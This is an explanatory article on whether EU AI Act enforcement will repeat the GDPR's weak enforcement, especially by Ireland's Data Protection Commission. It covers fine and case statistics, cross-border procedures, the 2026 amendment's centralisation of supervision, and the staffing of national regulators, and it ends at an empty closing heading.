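# Civil society warnings that AI Act enforcement will repeat the failures of the GDPR

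## What do the groups say went wrong with the GDPR?

European rights and consumer groups warn that the EU may enforce its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) as weakly as it has its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since May 2018, the GDPR has let national regulators order companies to change how they handle personal data and fine them up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The groups argue that regulators have seldom used these powers against the largest technology companies, and that the AI Act also relies heavily on national regulators.

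Four organisations are prominent in this debate. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which in its press release *Europe's Wild West* (2021) calls itself Ireland's oldest independent human rights campaigning organisation, has collected many of the figures. EDRi (European Digital Rights), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a "massive reopening" of the EU's core digital protections when the European Commission proposed changes to both the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Access Now campaigns on digital rights worldwide, and BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, represents national consumer associations. Some of the most striking figures come from a fifth group, noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded to bring complaints and lawsuits under the GDPR.

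The groups mix three explanations. Regulators may have too little money, they may lack the will or independence to act, or the law may divide powers among them badly. A bigger budget would help a regulator that is short of staff but would not make a reluctant one act. Neither money nor new leadership would change a rule that gives one country's authority control of a case.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few outright, such as social scoring. Systems are high-risk if they are part of regulated products or have listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit. The 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for these systems on testing, documentation and human oversight. Disclosure rules apply to chatbots and deepfakes, and most other systems face few or no requirements. General-purpose AI models, on which developers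 build other systems, have their own rules. The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises those models and some systems, but national market surveillance authorities supervise much of the rest. In Ireland, one of these authorities is the Data Protection Commission (DPC), the regulator that the groups criticise most. It is responsible for certain high-risk systems in law enforcement and biometrics, according to the health technology site Pulse+IT.

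### The one-stop shop, step by step

Under the GDPR, a single national authority, called the lead authority, runs a case that affects people in several countries, so that the company deals with one regulator instead of dozens. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, it is the DPC.

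A dispute over Google's location tracking shows how complaints reach the Irish DPC. In November 2018 consumer groups in the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and five other countries complained that Google lacked valid consent to collect people's locations, as Fortune (2018) reported, and BEUC's director-general accused the company of deceptive practices. A Dutch complainant goes to the Dutch authority, which establishes that the case crosses borders and passes the file to the DPC. The Dutch authority stays involved as a "concerned" authority but no longer runs the case. Most cross-border complaints reach the DPC this way. Of the 1,853 it received from May 2018 to the end of 2024, 63% were first lodged with another authority, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

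The DPC then chooses whether to dismiss the complaint, investigate it, or broker a settlement (which it calls an "amicable resolution") between the complainant and the company. It opened an inquiry into location data on its own initiative in 2020.

When an investigation ends, the DPC sends a draft decision to the concerned authorities, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If none objects, the draft binds them all. If one objects and the DPC rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit. The board decides by a two-thirds vote, or by simple majority if it cannot reach two thirds in time. The DPC must then issue a final decision that complies with the board's decision.

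The DPC issued its final decision in the location case on 21 September 2026, nearly eight years after the consumer groups complained. It fined Google €403 million for infringements that ran from May 2018 to February 2020, as Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*. Three other DPC inquiries into Google remained open, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026).

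The procedure is weakest between the complaint and the lead authority's draft decision. The GDPR tells the lead authority to submit a draft "without delay" but sets no deadline, and until it does, the other authorities and the board have no draft to object to or vote on. An authority can take emergency measures on its own territory, but these last at most three months and don't replace a final decision. In 2021 EU officials acknowledged that the board could not force the DPC to do its job, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland is 'worst bottleneck' for enforcing EU data privacy law*. They thought the Irish state was best placed to do so, and said the Commission could in theory open infringement proceedings against Ireland. That March Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, had complained that Germany had sent the DPC more than 50 complaints about WhatsApp, none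 of which it had closed. Estelle Massé of Access Now said the system depended on a few key authorities moving cases along, and "so far this is barely happening".

### Ryan's counts, 2020 to 2023

Johnny Ryan, a senior fellow at ICCL, has done much of the counting, but he is also a party to the dispute. In 2018 he complained to the DPC about real-time bidding, the system of instant auctions that targets online advertising at individuals. In 2024 Ireland's Court of Appeal rejected his claim that the DPC had failed to investigate fully (The Irish Times, *Court dismisses claim data watchdog failed to investigate alleged breach by Google*, 2024). His reports draw largely on official data, however, so others can check much of the arithmetic.

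Brave, the web browser company where Ryan worked before he joined ICCL, published the first report, *Europe's Governments Are Failing the GDPR*, in 2020. It found that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten technical specialists, and that half had budgets of €5 million a year or less. Ryan blamed governments for these shortages of staff and money.

A year later, Ryan and Toner (2021) measured the authorities' output in *Europe's enforcement paralysis*. Through freedom of information requests, they obtained the number of draft decisions each authority had entered in the EU system for exchanging cases. They subtracted this from the number of cases the authority led, as published by the EDPB, to find how many were unresolved. By May 2021 the DPC led 164 cases of Europe-wide significance and had sent four drafts, leaving 98% unresolved. Spain's authority had sent 41 drafts, covering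 52% of its cases, on a budget of €15.8 million, compared with Ireland's €19 million.

Much of *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) was still about underfunding. Technical specialists made up 9.7% of staff at EU authorities, and 14 national authorities had budgets below €5 million. On its web page for the report, ICCL adds that countries' investment in their authorities "is declining". That wording is loose, because combined budgets had grown from €162 million in 2016 to €294.6 million in 2021, and only the yearly rate of increase had fallen since 2018. The Irish figures were already hard to explain by underfunding, since the DPC had overtaken its Spanish counterpart in budget but produced a tenth as many drafts.

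The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, called the statistics inaccurate and told ITPro, for *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*, that the DPC had received more than 1,200 cross-border complaints from other authorities and resolved over 600. Both sets of numbers can be right, because Ryan and Toner counted draft decisions in the cases that the DPC led, while Doyle counted complaints, which the DPC can resolve without deciding whether the company broke the law. The number of cases also depends on the date and the definition. In April 2021, Ryan told the Irish parliament that the DPC had reached decisions in four of 196 cases, according to RTÉ's *Ireland 'bottleneck of GDPR investigation and enforcement' in EU*.

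Helen Dixon, then the data protection commissioner, offered a different defence, arguing that each case required analysis from first principles because there was so little case law. The same was true for Spain, but a draft about a small firm takes less work than one about Google, and the comparison of 41 drafts with four doesn't account for that difference.

*5 years* (Ryan, 2023) covers every final cross-border decision in the EDPB's public register from May 2018 to November 2022, plus three Irish decisions from January 2023 that the register did not yet show. It sorts the decisions by outcome and checks how often the board had issued a binding decision against each lead authority. ICCL corrected the results two weeks after publication because the EDPB had put one more decision into the relevant category. The corrected totals, in ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead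 of 5-year anniversary* (2023), are 29 fines and 50 compliance orders across all the countries in the system. ICCL regards the compliance order as the GDPR's most powerful tool because it makes a company change what it does with data.

ICCL's page for *5 years* (2023) reports 160 enforcement measures, 63% of them mere reprimands. That is about 101 reprimands, but adding the fines and orders brings the total to 180. The categories probably overlap, because one decision can carry both a reprimand and a fine.

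The share of Irish decisions that the board overruled to demand tougher action drew the most attention. ICCL first gave it as 75%, which The Irish Times and others reported, and then corrected it to 67%. Both percentages rest on a handful of cases, since 75% fits six decisions out of eight and 67% fits six out of nine. Still, Ryan found only one other country whose authority the board had overruled in this way, and only once. In the WhatsApp case of 2021, a board vote led the DPC to raise its fine from a proposed maximum of €50 million to €225 million.

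By then Ryan had changed his diagnosis, writing that lack of funding "does not appear to be the primary cause". The authorities' combined budget had doubled, from €167.1 million in 2016 to €337.6 million in 2022. The DPC's had risen by €18.3 million to €23 million, one of the five largest. Ten national authorities still had less than €2 million a year, so funding may still be a problem in some countries. Ryan's claim concerns the cases against the biggest companies, most of which are in Dublin.

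If money was not the main problem, two other causes could explain the numbers: the regulator's reluctance to enforce the law and the division of powers between authorities. A staff shortage would explain why a regulator produced few draft decisions, but not why the overruled drafts were milder than its peers wanted. Reluctance would explain that, and so might caution about an untested law, as Dixon argued. The long waits are also partly due to the division of powers, because the other authorities can move only as fast as the lead authority.

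### Fines on paper

The DPC answers the charge of leniency by pointing to its fines. Des Hogan, who now chairs it, told an Irish parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the DPC had levied over €4 billion, according to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*. The law firm CMS, which publicly tracks GDPR fines, had recorded about €6.11 billion across all countries by March 2026, so Ireland accounts for roughly two thirds of the total. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the DPC never punishes Big Tech, though the WhatsApp case shows that the board deserves some of the credit.

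By September 2026 the DPC had levied about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Under Irish law a court must confirm a fine before the company has to pay, and companies appeal. Hogan said companies were challenging the DPC in all but two of its large-platform cases.

Appeals can also delay the orders that ICCL values more than fines. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for sending European users' data to China and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The Irish High Court upheld the fine in June 2026 but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension, and TikTok can keep transferring the data in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). Hogan links the delay to the companies' very well-resourced legal teams, and he asked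 whether the Irish state wants similar ones. Neither the one-stop shop nor timidity at the DPC causes this delay, and money may matter more at the end of a case than Ryan allowed in his 2023 diagnosis.

### The record since 2025

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) now has more money, more staff and more work. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives a budget of €29.12 million, 295 staff and 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before. The DPC attributes part of the extra volume and complexity to people using AI tools to write their complaints. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints, up from 145, and four large inquiries. The final decisions in the report's timeline concern TikTok, a government department, a Dublin education board and a university. One decision a year against a large platform is a modest output for the lead authority of most of them, although the TikTok decision accounts for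 nearly all of the €530.8 million in fines for 2025.

Most complaints end without any formal decision. Using the DPC's own statistics, Ryan reported in 2023 that it had closed 83% of cross-border complaints by amicable resolution. In 2025 the DPC notified other authorities of 163 such resolutions, which suggests that the practice continues. The DPC says amicable resolution is often the best outcome for the individual, for instance when the complaint stems from a misunderstanding. Ryan objects to its use when a company has offended repeatedly or the matter affects many people, which he says contravenes the EDPB's guidelines. In those cases, a settlement resolves one person's complaint without changing how the company treats everyone else. When the DPC proposed a settlement in a dispute over Meta's refusal to let people opt out of targeted advertising, Ryan told the campaign group Ekō that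 the regulator was "procedurally evading its responsibility".

The most drastic figures come from noyb (2023), which used the DPC's annual reports to count 19,581 complaints and 37 formal decisions over five years. Only eight of those decisions began with a complaint, which means 0.04% of complaints led to a formal decision. The group also says it regularly hears from people whose complaints the DPC closed without their consent. This is a more serious charge than slowness, because a settlement requires both parties to agree.

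The percentage is weak evidence about the one-stop shop because, by noyb's own account, the vast majority of the complaints came from within Ireland. Many were probably also small matters that nobody needed to adjudicate. Counts of the complaints differ too. In 2021 noyb's *Irish DPC "handles" 99,93% of GDPR complaints, without decision?* put the total for 2020 alone at more than 10,000, while the highest figure for any year in the 2023 paper is 6,904. The pattern also extends beyond Ireland. LexisNexis' *EDPB statistics expose weak EU GDPR enforcement* (2025) reports that EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023 show fines in just 1.3% of cases across the EU.

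ICCL's criticism has shifted further from funding towards the regulator's independence. In 2021 it asked Ireland to appoint two more commissioners. The government did so, appointing the last of them, former Facebook and WhatsApp executive Niamh Sweeney, in October 2025. ICCL complained to the European Commission that Ireland had failed to safeguard the regulator's impartiality, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). A Commission spokesperson initially said the Commission had no power over such appointments, but RTÉ reported that by November it had opened an exchange with the Irish authorities.

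Ryan took the matter to the Irish parliament's justice committee on 24 March 2026, with documents that ICCL had obtained about the recruitment. Ryan (2026) wrote the next day that the selection criteria favoured general management and kept any serious enforcer off the shortlist. The interviews gave ten minutes to expertise, and a corporate lawyer who works for big technology companies led that part. Before the hearing, Ryan (2026) had also announced that the previous commissioner, Dixon, had just joined Meta's main law firm, and that she had tried to sue all the other EU authorities to resist investigating Meta's use of intimate data. The lawsuit, *DPC v EDPB*, was in fact against the board, and concerned whether the board could order the DPC to widen an investigation. The EU's General Court ruled in January 2025 that it could.

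In February, Hogan had already rejected the criticism of Sweeney's appointment, saying that anyone in the post would have come through a top-level, independent process. As Ryan describes them, the documents concern how Ireland chose a commissioner and do not show that she has favoured anyone. The DPC's slow years came before her appointment. The dispute has since reached the United Nations. Ryan (2026) reported in November that UN experts had contacted the Irish government about its supervision of Big Tech.

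The EU has adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which sets detailed procedural rules for complaints and investigations in cross-border GDPR cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027, with some transitional provisions, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Technology and Innovation*. The main change is that investigations must normally finish within 15 months, with up to 12 months more for the most complex. The Google location inquiry took more than six years. The regulation addresses the wait for a draft decision but keeps the one-stop shop, with the lead authority in charge. The deadline does not make lenient drafts stricter or cover the years that a fine then spends in the Irish courts.

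## Could companies choose a lenient regulator under the AI Act?

For most AI systems, a company cannot pick its regulator by choosing where to put its European headquarters. The AI Act has no lead authority for cross-border cases. It follows EU product safety law, under which each country's market surveillance authority can act against anything sold or used on its territory. The 2026 amendment moved many of the largest technology companies' systems to the EU AI Office, which has sole control over them.

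### Who supervises what

The original Act let the EU AI Office supervise AI systems whose developer had also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini app. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 75 to make that power exclusive and extend it to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group.

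The new Article 75 also gives the office sole authority over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Meta's assistant in Facebook and Instagram is one example. The office therefore oversees, under the AI Act, much of the consumer AI from companies that Ireland's data protection regulator supervises under the GDPR.

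National authorities keep four kinds of system even where one company built both the model and the system:

- systems related to products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and toys
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, so far as they fall under Article 74(6), the Act's rule on financial supervisors
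- systems for the administration of justice

These exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms. The office supervises the company that provides a system, but national authorities still supervise a separate company that uses it. An employer that buys a hiring tool therefore answers to its own country's authority, whoever supervises the seller.

| What the company provides | Who supervises the provider | When the main rules apply |
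|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | EU AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| A hiring tool built on the provider's own general-purpose model | EU AI Office | 2 December 2027 |
| A hiring tool built on another company's model | National authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety system for a power grid | National authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| A high-risk AI component in a medical device | National authorities | 2 August 2028 |

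The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but have been delayed. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late technical standards and governments that were slow to set up national authorities. The rules will not apply to systems already on the market when they start, or to later units of the same model, until the maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Access Now and seven other organisations, objects that this exemption rewards companies for launching before the rules start.

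### One hiring tool in four countries

Suppose an Irish company sells software that ranks job applicants to employers in France, Poland and Spain. It built the software on another company's model, and the high-risk rules already apply. The Spanish authority suspects that the tool gives lower rankings to women who have taken parental leave.

Article 79 of the AI Act lets the Spanish authority start work itself, rather than pass the file to Dublin and wait for a draft decision, as it would in a GDPR case against the Irish company. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the tool complies with the Act. If the tool doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. It also informs the Commission and the other countries if the problem reaches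 beyond Spain. The company must then correct the tool everywhere in the EU.

If the company does not comply, the Spanish authority can provisionally ban the tool in Spain and must notify the Commission and the other countries. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified, and the French, Polish and Irish authorities must take appropriate measures in their own markets. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a case stalls if the lead authority does not act.

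If the Irish authority objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the Spanish authority and the company, and to decide within six months of the original notification whether the ban is justified. If it is, every country must restrict the tool; otherwise, Spain must lift the ban. Neither article suspends the ban in the meantime. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the time to object falls to 30 days and the Commission's time to decide falls to 60 days.

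The Irish authority can therefore contest a ban but not prevent it, and the company has to deal with the strictest of the four regulators. This conclusion is based only on the text, since no authority can yet apply the procedure to the high-risk rules. Article 79 also corrects only the division of powers, so the tool stays on sale if all four authorities lack the money or the will to open a case.

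The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so the old bottleneck would also remain for part of the dispute. If the Irish company itself decides how to use applicants' data, the DPC would still lead any cross-border case about that use.

Zhou (2025), a Stanford law student, compares the GDPR and the AI Act in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* and sees the AI Act's lack of a one-stop shop as a possible weakness. Companies may have to deal with many national authorities, which may interpret the Act differently and have unequal expertise. Spain, for instance, has set up a single market surveillance authority, while Finland proposed to use ten existing ones. Zhou expects the GDPR's inconsistency to recur wherever national authorities are in charge, but to be less of a problem for general-purpose models because one EU body supervises them.

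However, inconsistency is a different problem from forum shopping. Zhou gives the GDPR example of Amazon, whose European headquarters are in Luxembourg but whose managers in Seattle reportedly approved requests for data access from the Luxembourg unit. A nominal headquarters like this can determine a company's lead authority under the GDPR, but it would not stop a Spanish regulator from acting under Article 79 of the AI Act.

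### The routes that remain

Providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), a letter to the Commission, warned that they could use this to forum-shop for "comparatively lax or under-resourced" authorities. The final Act leaves little room for this. The representative keeps documents and answers questions, but where it is based does not limit which authorities can restrict the system. Providers report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incident happened, or to the EU AI Office for systems under its control.

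A provider can also declare that its system is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this for systems in listed areas that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. The Irish ranking tool almost certainly would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. In October 2023, the consumer group BEUC and more than 100 other organisations called this self-exemption a critical loophole, according to BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

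The Commission then proposed that companies should no longer have to register exempted systems in a public EU database. This would have saved a company about €100, according to a Commission estimate cited in EDRi's February 2026 statement, *AI Omnibus*. The final law keeps the registration duty, but providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is on sale. They must still name the legal condition they rely on and show authorities their full assessment on request. But the Polish authority can no longer learn from the database whether an exempted system is on the Polish market.

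Under Article 80, any national authority can re-examine a system that its provider has exempted, treat it as high-risk, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Self-exemption is a way to avoid scrutiny altogether, but it is available on the same terms in every country, so it gives a company no reason to prefer one regulator to another.

Location matters more when a system needs an assessment before sale from a notified body, an outside testing organisation that may be public or private. A provider can generally choose a notified body in any EU country, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. The authorities of the notified body's own country monitor its work, so a provider could look for an undemanding assessor in a country that supervises assessors loosely. This risk follows from the Act's design, although ICCL treats notified bodies as a source of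 independent scrutiny in its letter.

The risk affects only a minority of systems. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can require a notified body, so the Irish hiring tool would not need one. For systems under the EU AI Office, the Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, so the provider cannot choose one. A national authority can also still use Article 79 when a system has a certificate.

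One country's authority can still depend on another's for evidence. The Spanish authority can demand documents and data sets directly from the Irish company. It can also use remote monitoring and obtain source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. ICCL had asked for remote inspections in 2022, partly because physical access may be unnecessary. But the Spanish authority would need Irish help to search an office in Dublin. In a February 2026 response to a draft of the amendment, Sweden pointed out that EU market surveillance law lets an authority refuse a request for enforcement that would significantly impair its own work (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An overstretched Irish authority could therefore slow the Spanish investigation without breaking any rule, although Spain could still impose a ban based on the evidence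 it had.

The groups make a related complaint about how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get AI Act documents. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies request them through a market surveillance authority. BEUC warned that this could cause bottlenecks in cross-border cases, and EDRi expects added friction and delay. The final text requires the market surveillance authority to grant access without undue delay and preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to ask companies directly.

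Under Article 75, the Irish company could also move supervision of the hiring tool from national authorities to the EU AI Office by replacing its supplier's model with a general-purpose model of its own. Few companies would develop a model for that reason, but the division of supervision is also unclear for corporate groups. According to the Council of the EU document, Italy and Czechia complained that the draft did not explain what counts as the same "undertaking", and Italy foresaw conflicts between the office and national authorities. The final text does not define the term either.

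### What the groups asked for

The groups' own papers are more cautious about a European regulator than their warnings might suggest. ICCL made its main requests on 15 February 2022, when the Act was still a draft. It asked for stronger inspection powers for national authorities, formal rights for complainants and public registration of all AI systems. On EU-level enforcement, it proposed only that an expert group consider "an expert enforcement support capacity", which would have helped national authorities without replacing them.

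In a 2024 joint letter, *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*, BEUC asked for national authorities free from political direction. On 5 February 2026, it opposed much of the proposed amendment but welcomed the EU AI Office's wider powers. It wrote that "one bottleneck should not replace another" and made its support for those powers conditional on safeguards, transparency and enough resources.

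In April, BEUC's *AI Omnibus* (2026) asked for a safeguard that would let national authorities open proceedings against very large platforms, and other systems under the Commission's control, where the Commission had not acted. The final text does not allow this. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the EU AI Office to act, and the office has four months to agree or give reasons for refusing. If it refuses, the authority cannot take over the case. Article 75 provides no equivalent of the EDPB's binding votes.

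EDRi and Access Now concentrated on the rest of the package. Access Now's Daniel Leufer attacked the package on the day the Commission published it, in Leufer (2025), *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission's Omnibus*. In their joint paper of June 2026, EDRi and Access Now urged the European Parliament to reject the whole amendment. In it, they neither asked for EU-level supervision nor objected to the new Article 75.

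Awkwardly for the groups, the change that does most to prevent large companies from choosing a national regulator came in a law that two of them wanted to stop. They objected to other parts of the law, which postponed the high-risk rules, shortened the public register and moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements into separate machinery rules. EDRi also complained that the Commission had relied heavily on discussions with industry. BEUC liked some parts of the law and opposed others, but in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) it too regretted the final deal.

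The European Parliament and Council justify central supervision mainly by the need for consistency with the Commission's existing powers over AI models and online platforms, and by the reach of the systems concerned. It was not a concession to these critics. A single supervisor can also suit companies, as the GDPR's one-stop shop does.

### Objections to a regulator in Brussels

National governments defended their own regulators while the amendment was under negotiation. Ireland urged caution about giving the Commission more power before anyone had assessed how the Digital Services Act's division of powers was working. It proposed that the EU AI Office should act on AI in very large platforms only if the authority in the company's country of establishment had not. It also argued that the draft undermined the country-of-origin principle, under which a company answers mainly to the authorities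 where it is established. Ireland's proposal would have worked much like the GDPR's one-stop shop, giving Irish authorities the first chance to act on many of the same companies.

Estonia objected, also in the Council of the EU document, that exclusive EU control might go further than necessary because it would apply to cases with no cross-border element. The Netherlands wanted national authorities to keep parallel powers over AI in public benefits, policing, migration and justice. The final exceptions meet some of these concerns, particularly for courts, but the office's control is still exclusive and extends beyond cross-border cases. Governments as a group did not resist centralisation. Their redraft consolidated the office's powers and added procedural guarantees for companies, according to MLex's *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes*.

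A more serious objection is that the Commission is a political body. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, point out that it writes and enforces digital law while negotiating on trade and security with the governments whose companies it supervises. Zenner advises a centre-right member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is a technology analyst. They write that the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 amid US tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026. These cases arose under other laws, but the EU AI Office is part of the Commission.

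The usual reply is that national regulators face pressure too, and that the EU AI Office has stronger tools. It can search business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, and the Court of Justice can review its decisions. But these tools matter only once the office decides to open a case. It must publish its findings of non-compliance, but the law does not require it to publish a refusal to act on a national authority's request. It can also close a case without a finding of non-compliance by accepting binding commitments from the company. It must publish these commitments and can reopen the case if the company breaks them.

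An independent EU agency would put some distance between enforcement and trade policy, but the Meroni doctrine, which the Court of Justice developed from a 1958 judgment, bars EU institutions from handing broad discretionary powers to separate bodies. Zenner and Koomen therefore propose two stages. In 2027 the EU would create a forum of existing EU-level bodies for data protection, platforms, AI and related fields, which the Commission would chair without a vote. The forum is meant to build shared methods and trust, but they concede that it would have no binding authority and would not close the enforcement gap.

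In the 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would then turn its Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency that could investigate and fine companies. Zenner and Koomen chose this agency partly because nobody has much interest in defending its present form. That may make the change politically easier, but an agency that decided whom to investigate and fine would need a new legal basis. Executive agencies carry out tasks on the Commission's behalf, and EU law currently bars them from tasks that require discretion over political choices.

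Part of their case against national enforcement is also out of date. They wrote on 15 September 2026 that the DPC had never completed an inquiry into Google, but it completed one six days later. Their proposed agency would in any case cover only very large services and providers of general-purpose models, so national authorities would still oversee the Irish hiring tool.

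## Do the AI Act's regulators have the money, staff and independence they need?

Governments have been slow to set up AI Act regulators, and the few published figures for money and staff are small. Article 70 of the Act requires every country to give its authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and the authorities must work independently and without bias. In *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, Lynch and Davis (2026) explain to members of the Irish parliament that the authorities must also have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks.

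Article 70 sets no minimum budget or number of staff, so governments are largely free to decide what is adequate. The GDPR also requires governments to fund their regulators properly, yet some data protection authorities have very small budgets.

### Late appointments

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study on the website AI-Regulation.com, found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had announced none and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Even these figures overstate the governments' progress, because the 14 countries with a known plan included Bulgaria, where a minor party had drafted it, and Germany, where the only available draft was unofficial and written before the government took office.

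Money was not among the main reasons the study found for the delays. French officials reportedly struggled to agree on which body should have which powers, Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill, and an early election slowed Germany down.

*The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026), an article for Oxford University's school of government, gives the latest available count. In early 2026, nine EU countries had officially designated their authorities and ten more were in the process of doing so. That left eight that had not proposed a structure, at least six months after the deadline.

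In September 2025, 31 organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, sent an open letter to the Commission and national governments. EDRi summarised the letter in *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation on track* (2025). The full text, on the website of the digital rights group epicenter.works, describes a vicious cycle in which talk of postponing the Act made governments hesitate, because they feared that a change in the law would waste their work, and their hesitation strengthened the case for postponement.

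The signatories asked the Commission to keep to the timetable without reopening the law, and to press governments to appoint and fund their authorities. They asked governments to pass implementing laws by the end of 2025, provide enough resources and include civil society in the new structures. Two months after the letter, the Commission proposed the amendment they had feared. The EU later cited the slow appointments as a reason to delay the high-risk rules, much as the signatories had warned.

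The signatories' complaint about missing national authorities was sound for the Act's outright bans, which had applied since February 2025 and depend largely on those authorities. It was weaker when they blamed the same gap for the lack of enforcement against general-purpose AI models, because the EU AI Office supervises those models and its enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

### One regulator or many

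The AI Act lets each country decide how many authorities to appoint. Poland and Lithuania have each chosen a single market surveillance authority, while France plans to involve 14 bodies. Most of the other governments with a plan have also divided the work among existing regulators. Spain has a specialist AI agency, but Króliński does not count it as the country's only market surveillance authority.

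The Polish government chose a single body mainly to save money. It argued in its impact assessment that AI specialists are scarce, that building a separate team at every regulator would be wasteful, and that the agencies would compete for the same people. A single authority is also more likely to interpret the Act consistently, but its staff must understand AI in hospitals, banks, schools and police forces. The government tries to solve this in its draft law by giving the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators seats on the new commission, KRiBSI.

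France's design has the opposite strengths. A financial regulator already understands lending and knows the companies involved, but it still needs people who can examine an AI model. With 14 bodies, France may have to hire such people separately for many of them or share them between bodies, and companies may get different answers to the same legal question.

In Poland, the effort to save money also weakened the regulator's independence. Earlier drafts gave KRiBSI its own support bureau with separate legal status. The finance ministry objected to the cost, and the February 2026 draft placed the staff responsible for daily enforcement in the Ministry of Digital Affairs. That ministry would control the budget and staff of a commission that is supposed to oversee the ministry's policy area independently. The draft also lets companies request binding opinions on how the Act applies to their products.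 Businesses want this service, but it could take specialists' time away from investigations.

### What ICCL wanted in Ireland

ICCL proposed a mix of the two designs in its *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024). Product safety regulators would supervise AI in the products they already checked, and a financial regulator would cover uses such as credit scoring. For banned practices and most other high-risk uses, ICCL wanted a central authority "such as the Data Protection Commission".

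This choice was surprising because, in the same submission, ICCL complained that Ireland was losing credibility through its "lethargic" enforcement of the GDPR. ICCL saw the AI Act as a chance for a fresh start and wanted the central authority to employ technical experts who could help all the other authorities. It did not explain why it chose the DPC, but it gave a likely reason a year later. Of the regulators named by then, only the DPC had a mandate covering fundamental rights, and ICCL believed the DPC was also the only Irish rights body with the necessary AI expertise.

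However, a regulator with expert staff could still be reluctant to act, and ICCL had concluded in 2023 that money was not the main cause of weak GDPR enforcement. The submission therefore asked for regulators with an "investigative and sceptical" culture as well as adequate budgets. It also proposed a pool of outside experts without conflicts of interest, and an advisory forum that would include civil society groups and trade unions. Neither body could force a regulator to open a case, though both might expose a timid one to other views.

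In 2025 ICCL surveyed the nine Irish bodies that were due to receive powers under the Act to protect fundamental rights, such as the Ombudsman for Children. None of the seven that replied had received extra resources or any indication that they soon would, and some said the government had told them it did not intend to provide any, according to the Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025).

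The bodies were surveyed about a year before they were due to receive their powers, and they had an interest in reporting a shortage. But the complaint persisted, and in October 2025 the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), a state body and one of the nine, asked a parliamentary committee for ring-fenced funding over several years.

At the same hearing, ICCL's executive director, Joe O'Brien, called for an independent national AI office with its own budget and commissioner (*AI office should be independent*, Law Society Gazette, 2025). The office was then part of the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, which promotes Irish business. By then the government had decided to divide supervision among existing regulators, so ICCL's proposal for a strong central authority had largely failed.

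### Ireland's 2026 law

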